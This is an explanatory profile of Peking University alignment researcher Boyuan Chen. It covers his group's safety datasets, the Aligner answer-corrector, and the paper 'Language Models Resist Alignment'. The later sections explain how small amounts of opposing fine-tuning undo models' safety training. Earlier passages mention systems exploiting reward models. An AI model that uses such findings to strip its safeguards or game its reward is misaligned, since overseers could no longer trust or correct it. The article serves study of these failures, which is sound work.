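# Boyuan Chen and AI alignment research at Peking University

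## Boyuan Chen's education, collaborators and route into alignment

Boyuan Chen (陈博远) entered Peking University as an undergraduate in 2022 and researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in line with their values. Chen has done almost all of this work in Professor Yaodong Yang's group at the university, and most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chen and four colleagues share first authorship of "Language Models Resist Alignment", which won a best paper award at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Chen's other work with the group includes safety datasets, a small model that corrects the answers of larger ones, and two long surveys, one of alignment research and one of deception by AI.

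### From Yuanpei College to the lab

Chen comes from Shandong, on China's east coast. In September 2022, Chen began a degree in artificial intelligence at Yuanpei College, an undergraduate college of Peking University. Chen's courses there included multi-agent systems, cognitive reasoning, and the foundations and alignment of large language models.

It is less clear when the research began. Chen's CV from mid-2025 lists work as a visiting researcher in Yang's lab from 2022 onwards, while Chen's homepage from about the same time lists an internship there from May 2023. Perhaps an informal period came before a formal one. The group's first paper with Chen's name on it, which introduced the BeaverTails safety dataset, appeared in July 2023. Chen was seventh of its ten authors, which fits either start date.

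Peking University's profile *Improving Lives with AI, One Question at a Time* (6 March 2026) describes Chen as a fourth-year undergraduate, so any description of Chen as a doctoral student was wrong at least until then. No dated source shows what Chen did after the expected graduation in 2026, and Chen names no later post in *Undergraduate Research Overview*.

Other researchers share Boyuan Chen's name, so a search for his education may well turn up someone else's. Another 陈博远 was, like him, a fourth-year undergraduate in Beijing in late 2025, but at Tsinghua University's Xingjian College. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, that student works at the intersection of mechanics and AI, won a special scholarship given to ten Tsinghua undergraduates that year, and is staying on for a doctorate under Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhang is also one of the senior names on the deception survey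 that Peking University's Chen co-led, which makes the two students even easier to confuse. A third 陈博远 completed a doctorate at MIT in 2025, works on robotics and on models that predict how the physical world behaves, and joined OpenAI the same year, according to MIT CSAIL's *Boyuan Chen*. A fourth is at Duke University. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the Peking University researcher as *Boyuan Chen 0008* to distinguish him from eight other people who publish under the name.

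### From games to human values

According to the university, Chen's interest in AI began in the second year of high school, with a lecture at a Peking University summer programme. The lecture raised the question of whether AI should be a parrot, which only mimics speech, or a crow, which works out how to get food in unfamiliar circumstances. Chen came away thinking that AI should be a crow and that Peking University was the place to work on it. The university published this neat story years later to celebrate an award, so it is better evidence of how Chen explains the choice now than of what Chen thought as a teenager.

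At university, Chen's interest focused on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Programs trained this way have learned to beat the best human players at games, and Chen wondered how code could come to understand a game's strategy better than people do. Peking University quotes Chen as then asking whether reinforcement learning, if it can teach AI to win games, could also "teach AI to understand true human values and intentions". That question led Chen to Yang's group.

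The difficulty is defining the reward. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which a computer can determine by counting points, but there is no comparable score for human values. Developers usually work around this by building a score from people's judgements, fairly late in the making of a chatbot.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in passages from a huge collection of books, web pages and code. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. The model can then produce fluent text on almost anything, but it does not reliably answer questions. If a user writes "I can't sleep, can I take two of my sleeping pills instead of one?", it may continue with a second worried message, because that is what often follows on a web forum. Fine-tuning is later training on a much smaller dataset to change how the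 model behaves. The dataset might contain thousands of questions with good answers, and after training on it the model will usually answer the sleeping pill question too.

It may still answer badly. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one, so developers collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people judged better. Say answer A tells the sleepless user to keep to the prescribed dose and ring a pharmacist, and answer B says that two pills are fine. The annotators pick A. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. In the standard set-up the scores turn into a prediction of what people will choose:

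P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person will choose A. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at −1, the chance is about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices.

Once there is a reward model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can begin. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually deduct points when the chatbot moves far from the original model, because training for the score alone tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

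The answer to Chen's question is a qualified yes. The reward model captures what people approved of, which helps only to the extent that they could tell a good answer from a bad one. They mostly can when the subject is sleeping pills, but when judging ten thousand lines of code they may simply pick the version that looks tidier.

### The two questions on the homepage

Chen's homepage lists two problems under the heading "Hamming question", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who liked to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were. The first is how to align systems smarter than humans, and how to align them on tasks that humans find hard to evaluate unaided. Researchers call methods for supervising AI on such tasks scalable oversight. Chen's CV also lists an interest in weak-to-strong alignment, which uses a weaker model to supervise or improve a stronger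 one. This matters because if future systems become more capable than the people in charge of them, all supervision will be weak-to-strong.

Chen's second answer is how to combine theory and experiment to embed moral values in AI. He gives moral reflection and moral progress as examples, and wants to approach alignment from a "socio-technical perspective", which includes people and institutions as well as code. Better oversight would not solve this problem, because annotators can understand an answer perfectly and still disagree about whether it is right. Annotators in 1800 would have approved of answers that now look monstrous, and a reward model trained on any one period's preferences will reproduce that period's mistakes.

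Judging by the publications, Chen has spent far more effort on the first question than on the second. None of the nine works on the undergraduate list is mainly about moral progress. In the research statement accompanying that list, Chen again names two guiding questions, but moral reflection is no longer one of them. The questions are now how to build capable, safe and trustworthy AI systems and how to supervise and align superhuman ones. Chen describes the question about superhuman systems as growing out of the other and also containing it.

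### The PKU-Alignment group

Yang is an assistant professor at the university's Institute for AI and chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile of a former fellow, lists earlier jobs at King's College London, Huawei's British arm and the insurer AIG, and a 2022 dexterous manipulation contest that Yang's team won. The lab, whose full name is the PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab), studies decision making, strategic interaction and value alignment, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023). The team releases its code and data under the name PKU-Alignment.

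Much of the team's work, like Chen's, involves reinforcement learning. Three of the four projects that PKU-Alignment displays most prominently on the code-sharing site GitHub are tools and tests for safe reinforcement learning, in which a program has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm below a fixed limit. A robot might earn points for reaching a goal quickly while its collisions are counted separately, and no number of points makes up for too many collisions. The fourth project, Safe RLHF, applies the idea to chatbots, rewarding helpfulness and limiting harmfulness. As a student, Chen was asking whether game-playing methods could teach values, and this work fits that question.

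Jiaming Ji is Chen's most frequent co-author. In early 2024 Ji was a first-year doctoral student under Yang, interested in safety alignment and AI safety. Peking University still listed Ji as a doctoral student from the 2023 intake in December 2025. Ji is listed first on six of the nine works in Chen's undergraduate list and shares first authorship of the other three. Chen is listed first on two, the deception survey and a dataset of conversations that mix text with images, shares first authorship of four more, and has a smaller listed role in the remaining three. Judging by these author lists, most of Chen's research is at least as much Ji's, though the lists don't record who had which idea.

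Tianyi (Alex) Qiu co-led the writing of the alignment survey and has pursued Chen's second question further. Manifund's *Tianyi Alex*, a profile on a funding site, describes ProgressGym, a framework and benchmark that Qiu built for what Qiu calls progress alignment, which aims to have AI systems emulate human moral progress rather than lock in current values. Qiu has since left the group. Foresight Institute's undated page *Tianyi Alex Qiu* lists Qiu as an AI Safety Fellow at Anthropic in London, after a period at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. It also includes the prize-winning ACL paper among research that Qiu led, though Qiu shares equal first authorship of that paper with four others.

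Juntao Dai also publishes as Josef Dai, and the BeaverTails paper appears under one name in Chen's list and the other in dblp's. Dai has worked on safety in the group. dblp's *Josef Dai* lists Dai as first author of the 2024 Safe RLHF paper, and Dai was one of three joint first authors of BeaverTails. By April 2025 Dai was a researcher at BAAI's LLM Safety Center, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025). Yang is BAAI's chief scientist for LLM safety.

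Chen also taught with these people. In 2024 Ji, Qiu, Chen and Yang prepared a tutorial, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, for China's national conference on computational linguistics. Chen's collaboration with Dai, Ji and Yang has lasted into Chen's final year or beyond it. With others, the four co-wrote Zhu, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), an ACL paper on the safety of models that handle both images and text over several turns of conversation.

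### Honours, and claims that rest on one source

Chen's first substantial award was a research grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, in its first round for undergraduates. The grant is dated 2023–2024 in Chen's CV but listed under 2024 on the homepage. According to the CV, Chen was the only AI undergraduate at Peking University to receive it in 2023. The project was on "residual alignment", where the residual is the difference between a worse answer and a better one. The idea behind Aligner, the answer-correcting model the group released in February 2024, is to train a small model to supply that difference.

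In June 2024, Chen received a 20,000-yuan scholarship that the AI company SenseTime gives to 25 students across China each year. Yuanpei College gave Chen its Young Scholar Award in March 2025. Peking University then named Chen and Ji among its Students of the Year for 2025.

In its profile marking this last honour, Peking University reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has adopted Chen's security technology. The university does not name the technology or explain how the regulator uses it, and is the only source for the claim. It also credits Chen and teammates with an unnamed medical model that covers more than 6,000 diseases, is in use at several hospitals and has been used over 100,000 times. Chen is fifth author on Med-Aligner, a medical version of the answer-correcting model, but the team trained that model on records spanning 4,353 types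 of disease. The hospital system could be a later version of it or a different project.

In the CV, Chen also reports a key role in aligning, deploying and releasing HKGAI-v1, described there as Hong Kong's first large language model. This claim has slightly more support, because the Berggruen Institute credits Yang with a leading part in aligning the Hong Kong models. As Yang's student, Chen may well have worked on them, but neither account shows how much of the work was Chen's.

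## Safety datasets and a small model that corrects answers

### Helpful and harmful at once

Chen's first paper with the group was about the preference data used in RLHF. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make methamphetamine, and one answer gives clear, complete instructions while another refuses. An annotator who has to pick the better answer must weigh usefulness against danger, but the dataset records only the choice. A developer who later wants a more or less cautious chatbot can't tell how the annotator weighed the two.

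*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. By its definitions, accurate and thorough instructions for making methamphetamine are helpful but also extremely harmful. Annotators first checked each question and answer as a pair against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, and marked the pair safe only if it carried no risk in any of them. This is because a good answer can remove the risk in a harmful question. For example, if a user asks how to hurt an ex and the chatbot talks the user out of it, the pair is safe. Annotators then ranked several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

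The dataset contains 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only 99,734 of the pairs are distinct. About three people labelled each one, which let the team measure disagreement. Annotators agreed about 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. Choosing between two answers at random would produce 50% agreement, so the reward models learn from noisy comparisons. The noise averages out over hundreds of thousands of comparisons if the mistakes are random, but not if the annotators share a bias.

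A year later, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) released 265,000 question-answer pairs labelled across 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Chen was one of its four core authors. Minor harm is brief, affects individuals and needs no outside help to put right. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs a professional or the government to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups, lasts a long time and takes national or international resources to repair. People and AI models labelled the pairs together, which the team says made the labels more consistent.

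This dataset also includes single, overall preferences, so the team could test whether separate labels give better results. They trained three models with each kind of label, and separate labels did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness for all three. The model based on Llama 2 scored 94.0% on harmlessness against its earlier version when trained with separate labels, and 88.6% with single ones. But the team used ordinary RLHF with the single labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the labels.

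### Chen's doubts about supervising stronger systems

Both datasets rely on people being able to tell which answer is better. Chen, then a second-year student, worries in the essay *Research Statement* about what happens when they can't. Much work on scalable oversight assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one, as with a sudoku that takes half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Chen doubts that this always holds.

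He also objects to particular schemes. Iterated distillation and amplification and recursive reward modelling both break a hard task into parts that people can handle with AI help. Chen argues that this makes it difficult to find the best way of doing the whole task. In recursive reward modelling, a system may also learn to exploit its reward model instead of doing the task. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Chen objects that debate depends on honesty, which is hard to secure when time is short and a model can take in only a limited amount of text. These worries are reasonable, but Chen gives each only about a sentence and doesn't test any of them.

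Chen's alternative is weak-to-strong alignment, a term he uses for three things. The first is to make the weak model more capable until it can supervise the strong one, which is also an idea behind scalable oversight. The second is to train the strong model on the weak model's labels, in the hope that it will reason its way past any wrong labels instead of copying them, and that what it learns from correct labels on a different or easier task will carry over. The third is to attach the weak model to the strong one as an add-on that helps it learn.

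Aligner, the group's answer-correcting model, is an add-on of this kind. Chen writes that it is based on the idea that evaluation or correction is "sometimes easier than generation". He has just doubted the same premise without the "sometimes", so it matters a lot when the premise holds.

### How Aligner corrects an answer

Ji and Chen share first authorship of *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which was an oral presentation at the NeurIPS 2024 conference. In the paper's set-up, a user sends a question to a large model, which writes an answer. Aligner, a separate and usually much smaller model, reads both and writes a corrected version for the user. The large model stays unchanged. Since Aligner needs nothing from the large model but the text of its answer, it also works with models whose owners keep the internals private.

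To train it, the team collected 27,000 questions and had various open models answer them. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrected answers, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The team told the two AI editors to change as little as possible and to leave harmless answers alone. The result was about 50,000 sets of question, original answer and correction. Training then minimises

−E[log μ(correction | original answer, question)]

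where μ is the probability that Aligner gives to the correction after reading the question and the original answer, and E is the average over the training set. Aligner writes a piece of a word at a time, and each piece adds to the penalty. If Aligner gives the right next piece a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formula without the original answer, so the team had to change only one line of code.

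Having the original answer makes Aligner's job easier, because it can copy whatever is already good. The team encouraged this copying by first training Aligner on examples where the "correction" was identical to the original, and then on real corrections.

In one of the team's examples, a parent has caught their daughter watching YouTube on her tablet after telling her not to. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, advises taking the tablet away. Aligner reads the parent's message and this advice, then writes a longer reply that acknowledges the parent's anger, suggests an honest conversation about the rules instead of taking the tablet away, and proposes letting the daughter earn back her privileges. The reply is kinder, but the last suggestion is odd because she hasn't lost any privileges.

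### What the tests found

The team tested Aligner in three sizes, with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tests used answers from 11 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and several versions of Llama 2, all now long superseded. The questions came from five collections. Two of them, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, consist of questions meant to draw out harmful answers.

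The scores are net win rates: the number of times the corrected answer beat the original, minus the number of times it lost, divided by all comparisons including ties. If Aligner wins 95 out of 200 comparisons, loses 60 and ties 45, it scores 17.5%. The 7-billion-parameter Aligner scored as follows:

| Model corrected | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Truthfulness, TruthfulQA |
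|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 16.3% | 25.8% | 28.0% | −1.2% |
| Claude 2 | 58.4% | 69.4% | 30.3% | 42.1% | 2.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9% | 38.2% | 47.0% | 70.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2% | −6.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 27.6% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 4.0% |

In the research statement, Chen reports that GPT-4 gained 17.5% in helpfulness and 26.9% in harmlessness. Both figures match the final paper's averages over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, although the paper's conclusion gives 17.0% for helpfulness, probably by mistake. The average helpfulness gain of 68.9% in the abstract comes from tests of empathy and of summarising conversations. The average helpfulness gain on the two sets of dangerous questions was 21.9%.

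Llama2-70B-Chat and GPT-4 both already had safety training, but Aligner improved the harmlessness of Llama2-70B-Chat's answers only a little and GPT-4's much more. Prior safety training therefore doesn't determine how much Aligner can help.

A simpler alternative is to ask the large model to criticise and revise its own answer. When GPT-4 did this, its helpfulness improved more than with Aligner (by 26.6%), but its harmlessness improved less (by 15.3%).

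### Who judges the answers

GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections that Aligner was trained on and also did much of the judging, so its judgments may have favored answers in its own style. The team also instructed it to avoid ties where possible, so answers that were only slightly but consistently more polished could produce a high net win rate.

The gains from Aligner are unlikely to reflect only GPT-4's preferences as a judge. In a blind comparison, human ratings showed that the 2-billion-parameter Aligner improved the harmlessness of GPT-4's answers by 25.4%, compared with 29.2% when GPT-4 was the judge. For helpfulness, human ratings showed a slightly larger gain than GPT-4's did.

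Length is harder to rule out, because people may like longer answers too. Aligner made Claude 2's answers more than three times as long on average and GPT-4's about 60% longer, and Claude 2 had some of the biggest helpfulness gains. But Alpaca-7B's answers improved a great deal while staying the same length. Adding the smallest Aligner also raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, from 55.0% to 58.3%. Length probably explains only part of the gains, and only for some models.

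### Errors that the small model can't see

Aligner has to detect mistakes to fix them without changing good answers. When the 7-billion-parameter Aligner corrected answers to high-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's results improved by 0.11%, while those of Llama2-7B-Chat, which is far weaker at mathematics, improved by 12.8%. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, GPT-4's results got slightly worse. This pattern would be expected if Aligner's own knowledge limits what it can correct. Its big gains with GPT-4 were on dangerous questions, where improving an answer often depends more on changing its manner than on adding knowledge.

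Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, tried to measure directly how well correctors recognize harmful answers. When they asked Aligner whether an answer was harmful, it returned a rewritten answer instead of a yes or no, so they counted the original as safe if Aligner left it mostly intact. A similar corrector called ethical-aligner caught up to 98.7% of harmful answers, but it also altered so many safe ones that its accuracy was below 60%, which made its changes a poor guide to which answers were harmful.

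This limits Aligner's use in supervising superhuman systems, whose most worrying errors may be the ones that weaker supervisors miss. The team did try training larger models on Aligner's corrections. A 70-billion-parameter model that imitated them became 61.6% more harmless and 8.2% more helpful on the net win measure. When the team instead trained Alpaca-7B to prefer the corrections to the original answers, the resulting models were more harmless but too guarded. Their helpfulness fell by 38.9% with RLHF and by 51.3% with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference data without a separate reward model.

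It is also unclear which answers Aligner corrected here. The team describes the method as correcting the strong model's own answers, but a note to the results lists Alpaca-7B as the source of all the answers. If the note is right, the larger models learned from improved versions of a small model's answers, which would be much weaker evidence that Aligner can teach a strong model something new.

Later researchers have tried to rely less on the small model. *Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a version that corrects one sentence at a time, to draw more on the large model's knowledge and less on the small model's. *P-Aligner* (2025) instead uses the small model to improve the user's instruction before the large model answers, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 28.35% across the tests. Because the small model doesn't edit the answer, it can't make a good answer worse or fix a bad one.

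### The cost of a second model

Aligner takes relatively few resources to train. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Ji and colleagues estimate that DPO needs 11.25 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter Aligner, and RLHF 22.5 times. But Aligner adds computation to every user query, because it has to process the large model's answer and generate another. The team acknowledges this and suggests smaller Aligners as one remedy.

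Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) object in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* that a separate corrector must process the whole conversation from scratch, and that developers may also need several detectors to identify the type of harm in an answer. They instead build the corrector into the large model as small sets of extra weights that switch on when needed. One set identifies the type of harm and activates one of six others to fix it, while the model reuses the computation it has already done. But this requires access to the large model's weights, so an outsider couldn't use it to correct GPT-4. Campbell and colleagues still train their system on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF data.

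*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) presents a method called AlignX and compares it with Aligner. AlignX did better on honesty, but Aligner had fewer safety violations.

### Correcting medical answers

Medicine is a natural place to try answer correction because a hospital may want to use a general chatbot it can't retrain. In *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios*, Meng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter corrector on 267,524 anonymised medical records from 21 hospital departments.

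The team tested Med-Aligner on eight models, including GPT-4. Average helpfulness gains on three medical question sets ranged from 27.3% to 41.3%, and harmlessness gains on two general safety sets were 10.9% and 16.6%. The median gain in truthfulness was only 1.7%. Reward and cost models trained on preferences curated by medical experts scored the answers.

The helpfulness figures may be too high. The *Aligner-Med Model Card* from clinic-research describes a medical corrector with almost the same name and lists among its training data the three medical question sets that Meng and colleagues used for testing. If this is the same model, it may have trained on some of the test questions, unless the team held those back. Meng and colleagues also used only offline data and ran no clinical trials, as they acknowledge, so their results don't show whether patients would be better off.

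### Conversations with pictures

Chen is listed first on InterMT, a NeurIPS 2025 spotlight paper, and shares first authorship with Donghai Hong and Ji. Most preference data covers a single question and answer, but people often find out what they want as they go along. A user might ask for a drawing of a vase and then, after seeing it, want the vase moved or restyled.

In *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected preferences over conversations that mix text and images. Starting from 15,604 opening questions, AI agents wrote follow-up questions and answers, using other tools to create, edit or find images. This produced 52,600 conversations with about five images each. Human annotators supplied 32,459 sets of preferences. They judged single turns on four qualities, such as whether the text matched the image, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the assistant kept track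 of the context. The conversations are simulated, so real users may change direction in ways that the agents didn't.

The team also trained models to predict these preferences. Judgements of single turns were more useful for this than judgements of whole conversations. Training on more turns helped the models predict preferences in later turns, but the benefit shrank as the conversations went on.

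Existing models did badly as judges. The team asked five of them, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which of two responses was better, and on average they matched the human choice between 50% and 55% of the time. Some of the mismatch could come from people disagreeing with each other, as the BeaverTails annotators often did. The models came close to human level at recognising whether a conversation had completed its crucial steps. Chen and colleagues concluded that AI feedback wasn't yet ready to replace human annotators. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may judge better.

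Still, the result fits Chen's earlier doubt that judging is easier than producing. GPT-4o was one of the models that helped create the conversations, and when choosing between two responses to a single turn, it agreed with people 50.3% of the time.

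## Why fine-tuned models drift back towards their earlier behaviour

Better preference data is useful only if the model retains what it learns from it. By 2024, researchers had found that a little further fine-tuning could make a safety-trained model unsafe again, and that even harmless training data could weaken its safeguards. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

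The team posted the paper in June 2024 with eight authors, four of them marked as equal contributors. The prize-winning final version (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ACL in Vienna in July 2025 with ten authors, five of them equal contributors. Chen is listed fourth in both.

### Elasticity, resistance and rebound

The team calls this drift "elasticity". A model aligned on a large dataset is elastic if a simple method can bring it back close to its earlier behaviour using far less data. The team calls this process "inverse alignment".

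Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behaviour, so that training it away from that behaviour is harder than training it back. Rebound is the tendency of a more strongly aligned model to return to its earlier behaviour faster under opposite training.

A model "resists" change here in the way a stiff hinge does, not because it wants to stay the same. Neither the theory nor the experiments require a model to have goals or to know that it is in training, so this resistance is a different subject from deliberate deception.

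### Predicting text and compressing it

The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing data. To send a text in as few bits as possible, the sender uses short codes for likely words and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal code for a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2 after "The capital of France is", the word takes one bit. At a probability of 1/1,024, it would take ten. The receiver can decode the message by running the same model.

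Pre-training minimises the total number of bits needed to encode a text, apart from the choice of logarithm. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well, and if it starts to compress it worse, it is forgetting the dataset.

The team's proofs require a simplified setting in which every text is a string of 0s and 1s and a dataset is a tree that branches at each digit. A model with a limited number of parameters can't store the whole tree, so the team cuts it off at a depth that depends on the model's size. What remains is then compressed with Huffman coding, a standard method that gives shorter codes to more common items.

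The theorem uses a normalised compression rate for each dataset:

normalised rate = γ − log M

Here γ is the average code length for that dataset under a model trained on all the data, and M is the number of endpoints in the dataset's cut-off tree. If every endpoint were equally likely, each would have a code length of log M. The normalised rate is therefore zero for a model that gives every endpoint the same probability and negative for one that has learned something. Confusingly, a rising "compression rate" means worse compression.

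### The theorem

Call the pre-training data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and a small later dataset, the perturbation, D₃. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is very small. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for the normalised rates of D₁ and D₂. The theorem in the final version is:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl < 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0

The symbol Θ means "of the same order as". As the perturbation grows, the model compresses the alignment data worse and the pre-training data slightly better. The change for the alignment data is about k times as large.

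If the pre-training data contains 100 million texts, the alignment data 10,000 and the perturbation 100, then k is 10,000. When the alignment data's rate rises by one unit, the pre-training data's rate falls by only about one ten-thousandth of a unit, so the model loses its alignment but keeps almost all of its pre-training.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them puts the same force on both, so a spring 10,000 times stiffer than the other stretches one ten-thousandth as far. Stiffness corresponds to dataset size, and stretch corresponds to the change in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution is from the dataset's.

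The spring comparison helps readers remember the ratio, but it doesn't go much further. Both springs get longer, whereas one rate in the theorem rises and the other falls, and the team ignores the signs to make the two cases match. A stretched spring also returns by itself when the pulling stops, while a fine-tuned model changes only when somebody trains it again.

### What the theorem leaves out

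The signs are a weak point. In the June 2024 version, the model compressed both datasets worse, but the loss was smaller for the pre-training data. In the later proof, compression of the pre-training data improves, but the proof treats the three datasets as unrelated, and under that assumption the signs should be reversed. The proof replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the weights of an item in the first two datasets. This matters even when k is huge, because the team is calculating a tiny difference between two nearly equal terms, and the discarded part is as large as that difference. Keeping it preserves the factor of k but makes the compression rate fall for the alignment data and rise for the pre-training data.

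The theorem on Peking University's project page for the paper has an extra assumption that fixes this. It assumes that the pre-training data has three equal parts, that the alignment data resembles the second part, and that the perturbation resembles the third. The signs then come out as stated. The assumption is reasonable if the later training uses, for instance, abusive language similar to some of the web text the model was pre-trained on, but less so if the material is new to the model.

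The theorem also assumes that the weights in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for much of the total, just as a few people hold much of the wealth. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. It is an open question whether the answers in an alignment dataset do too, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

A more serious problem is that the model in the theorem trains on all three datasets at once, whereas real models go through pre-training first, then alignment, then whatever training a later user adds. When all the data is mixed together, a small third dataset has little effect. By the proof's formulas, it changes the alignment data's rate by an amount of the order of l/k, which is about one in a million in the example above. Real models can lose their safety training much faster than that. So the theorem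 may help to explain why models lose alignment before general ability, but it can't explain why they lose it so quickly, and the experiments matter more for that question.

### Moving between snapshots

To test resistance, the team fine-tuned a pre-trained model and saved a snapshot after each third of the data. Each snapshot then generated answers to new prompts. The team trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones (forward alignment) and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones (inverse alignment), and compared the training losses. A lower loss means the model fits its new data more closely.

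The base models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. The fine-tuning data came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, from TruthfulQA and from BeaverTails. Each combination of model and dataset had three pairs of snapshots, making 27 comparisons, and going back to the earlier snapshot produced the lower loss in all of them. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, moving from the second snapshot to the first gave a loss of 0.1589, against 0.2018 in the other direction. Some gaps are tiny. On TruthfulQA, the same model's losses between the second and third snapshots were practically tied, at 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward. The consistency is more convincing than the size of the gaps, but the comparisons share snapshots, so they aren't 27 independent pieces of evidence.

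The loss may be lower simply because the two directions use different answers as training data and the earlier snapshot's answers are easier to predict. If those answers are shorter or more repetitive, any model will have a lower loss on them.

An additional test on Llama 2 7B partly answers this objection. The team measured the KL divergence between each retrained snapshot and the snapshot it was supposed to match. A perfect match scores zero however predictable the answers are. Between the first two snapshots, the divergence was 0.28 after going back and 0.46 after going forward. Between the second and third, it was 0.28 and 0.38. So easy answers don't fully explain the asymmetry, at least for this model, though they may still be quicker to learn.

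But in these tests the model returns to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the pre-trained model. It has already passed through that stage, so returning to it might be easier than reaching a new state even if pre-training exerts no pull.

### More training, faster loss

In the rebound tests, the team trained models on one kind of text and then on its opposite. One test used positive film reviews from IMDb followed by negative ones, and a sentiment classifier measured what share of the models' writing was positive. The other used safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset followed by unsafe ones, and a separate model scored how safe the models' replies were. The first stage used between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and the second always used fewer than 10,000.

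Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern on both tasks. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but dropped faster once the opposite training started and ended up scoring lower than models with less positive training. After the initial drop, scores levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to rebound, because the model is still far from its pre-trained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance, because by then it has nearly returned to that behaviour.

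The team also measured how much opposing data it took to bring a model's KL divergence from its pre-trained version below a small threshold. Llama 2 7B needed about 24% less unsafe data after training on 10,000 safe examples than after 1,000, and Gemma 2B needed about 35% less, even though the models with more safety training had started further from their pre-trained versions.

The order of the two stages doesn't seem to matter. When the team trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, the models with more negative training returned to positive responses faster. Elasticity is therefore not limited to good behaviour. On Llama 2 7B, the pattern also held when the team switched the second stage to RLHF, DPO or either of two related techniques.

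### Larger models and more pre-training

The team then compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models lost their positive training faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The team also found elasticity in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the trend continued to today's much larger systems, their alignment would be easier to undo than that of any model in the paper. But three sizes from one family are weak evidence that the trend would extend that far, and the theorem doesn't directly predict it, because k depends on the amount of data, not the size of the model.

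Varying the amount of pre-training data tests the theory more directly. TinyLlama is a small open model whose developers released snapshots from different points in its pre-training. The team fine-tuned snapshots taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and those with more pre-training rebounded more strongly. Earlier snapshots, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, showed the same trend. These results agree with the theorem, in which a larger D₁ means a larger k, but they would also agree with any other theory in which longer pre-training makes a model respond more sharply to new data.

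Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to check elasticity systematically throughout pre-training and alignment. They also leave open whether elasticity occurs in models that handle images, and how much training data a model needs before it appears.

### Is pre-training really doing the pulling?

In the rebound results, the models with the most positive training ended up the most negative, which the spring picture alone doesn't explain. If the only force on a model were a pull towards its pre-trained behaviour, a model that started further away might fall faster, but it should never overtake one that started closer. Similarly, two springs of the same kind, released from different lengths, don't swap places on the way back if friction is high enough to stop them from bouncing. The models must therefore differ in something besides their distance from their pre-trained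 behaviour.

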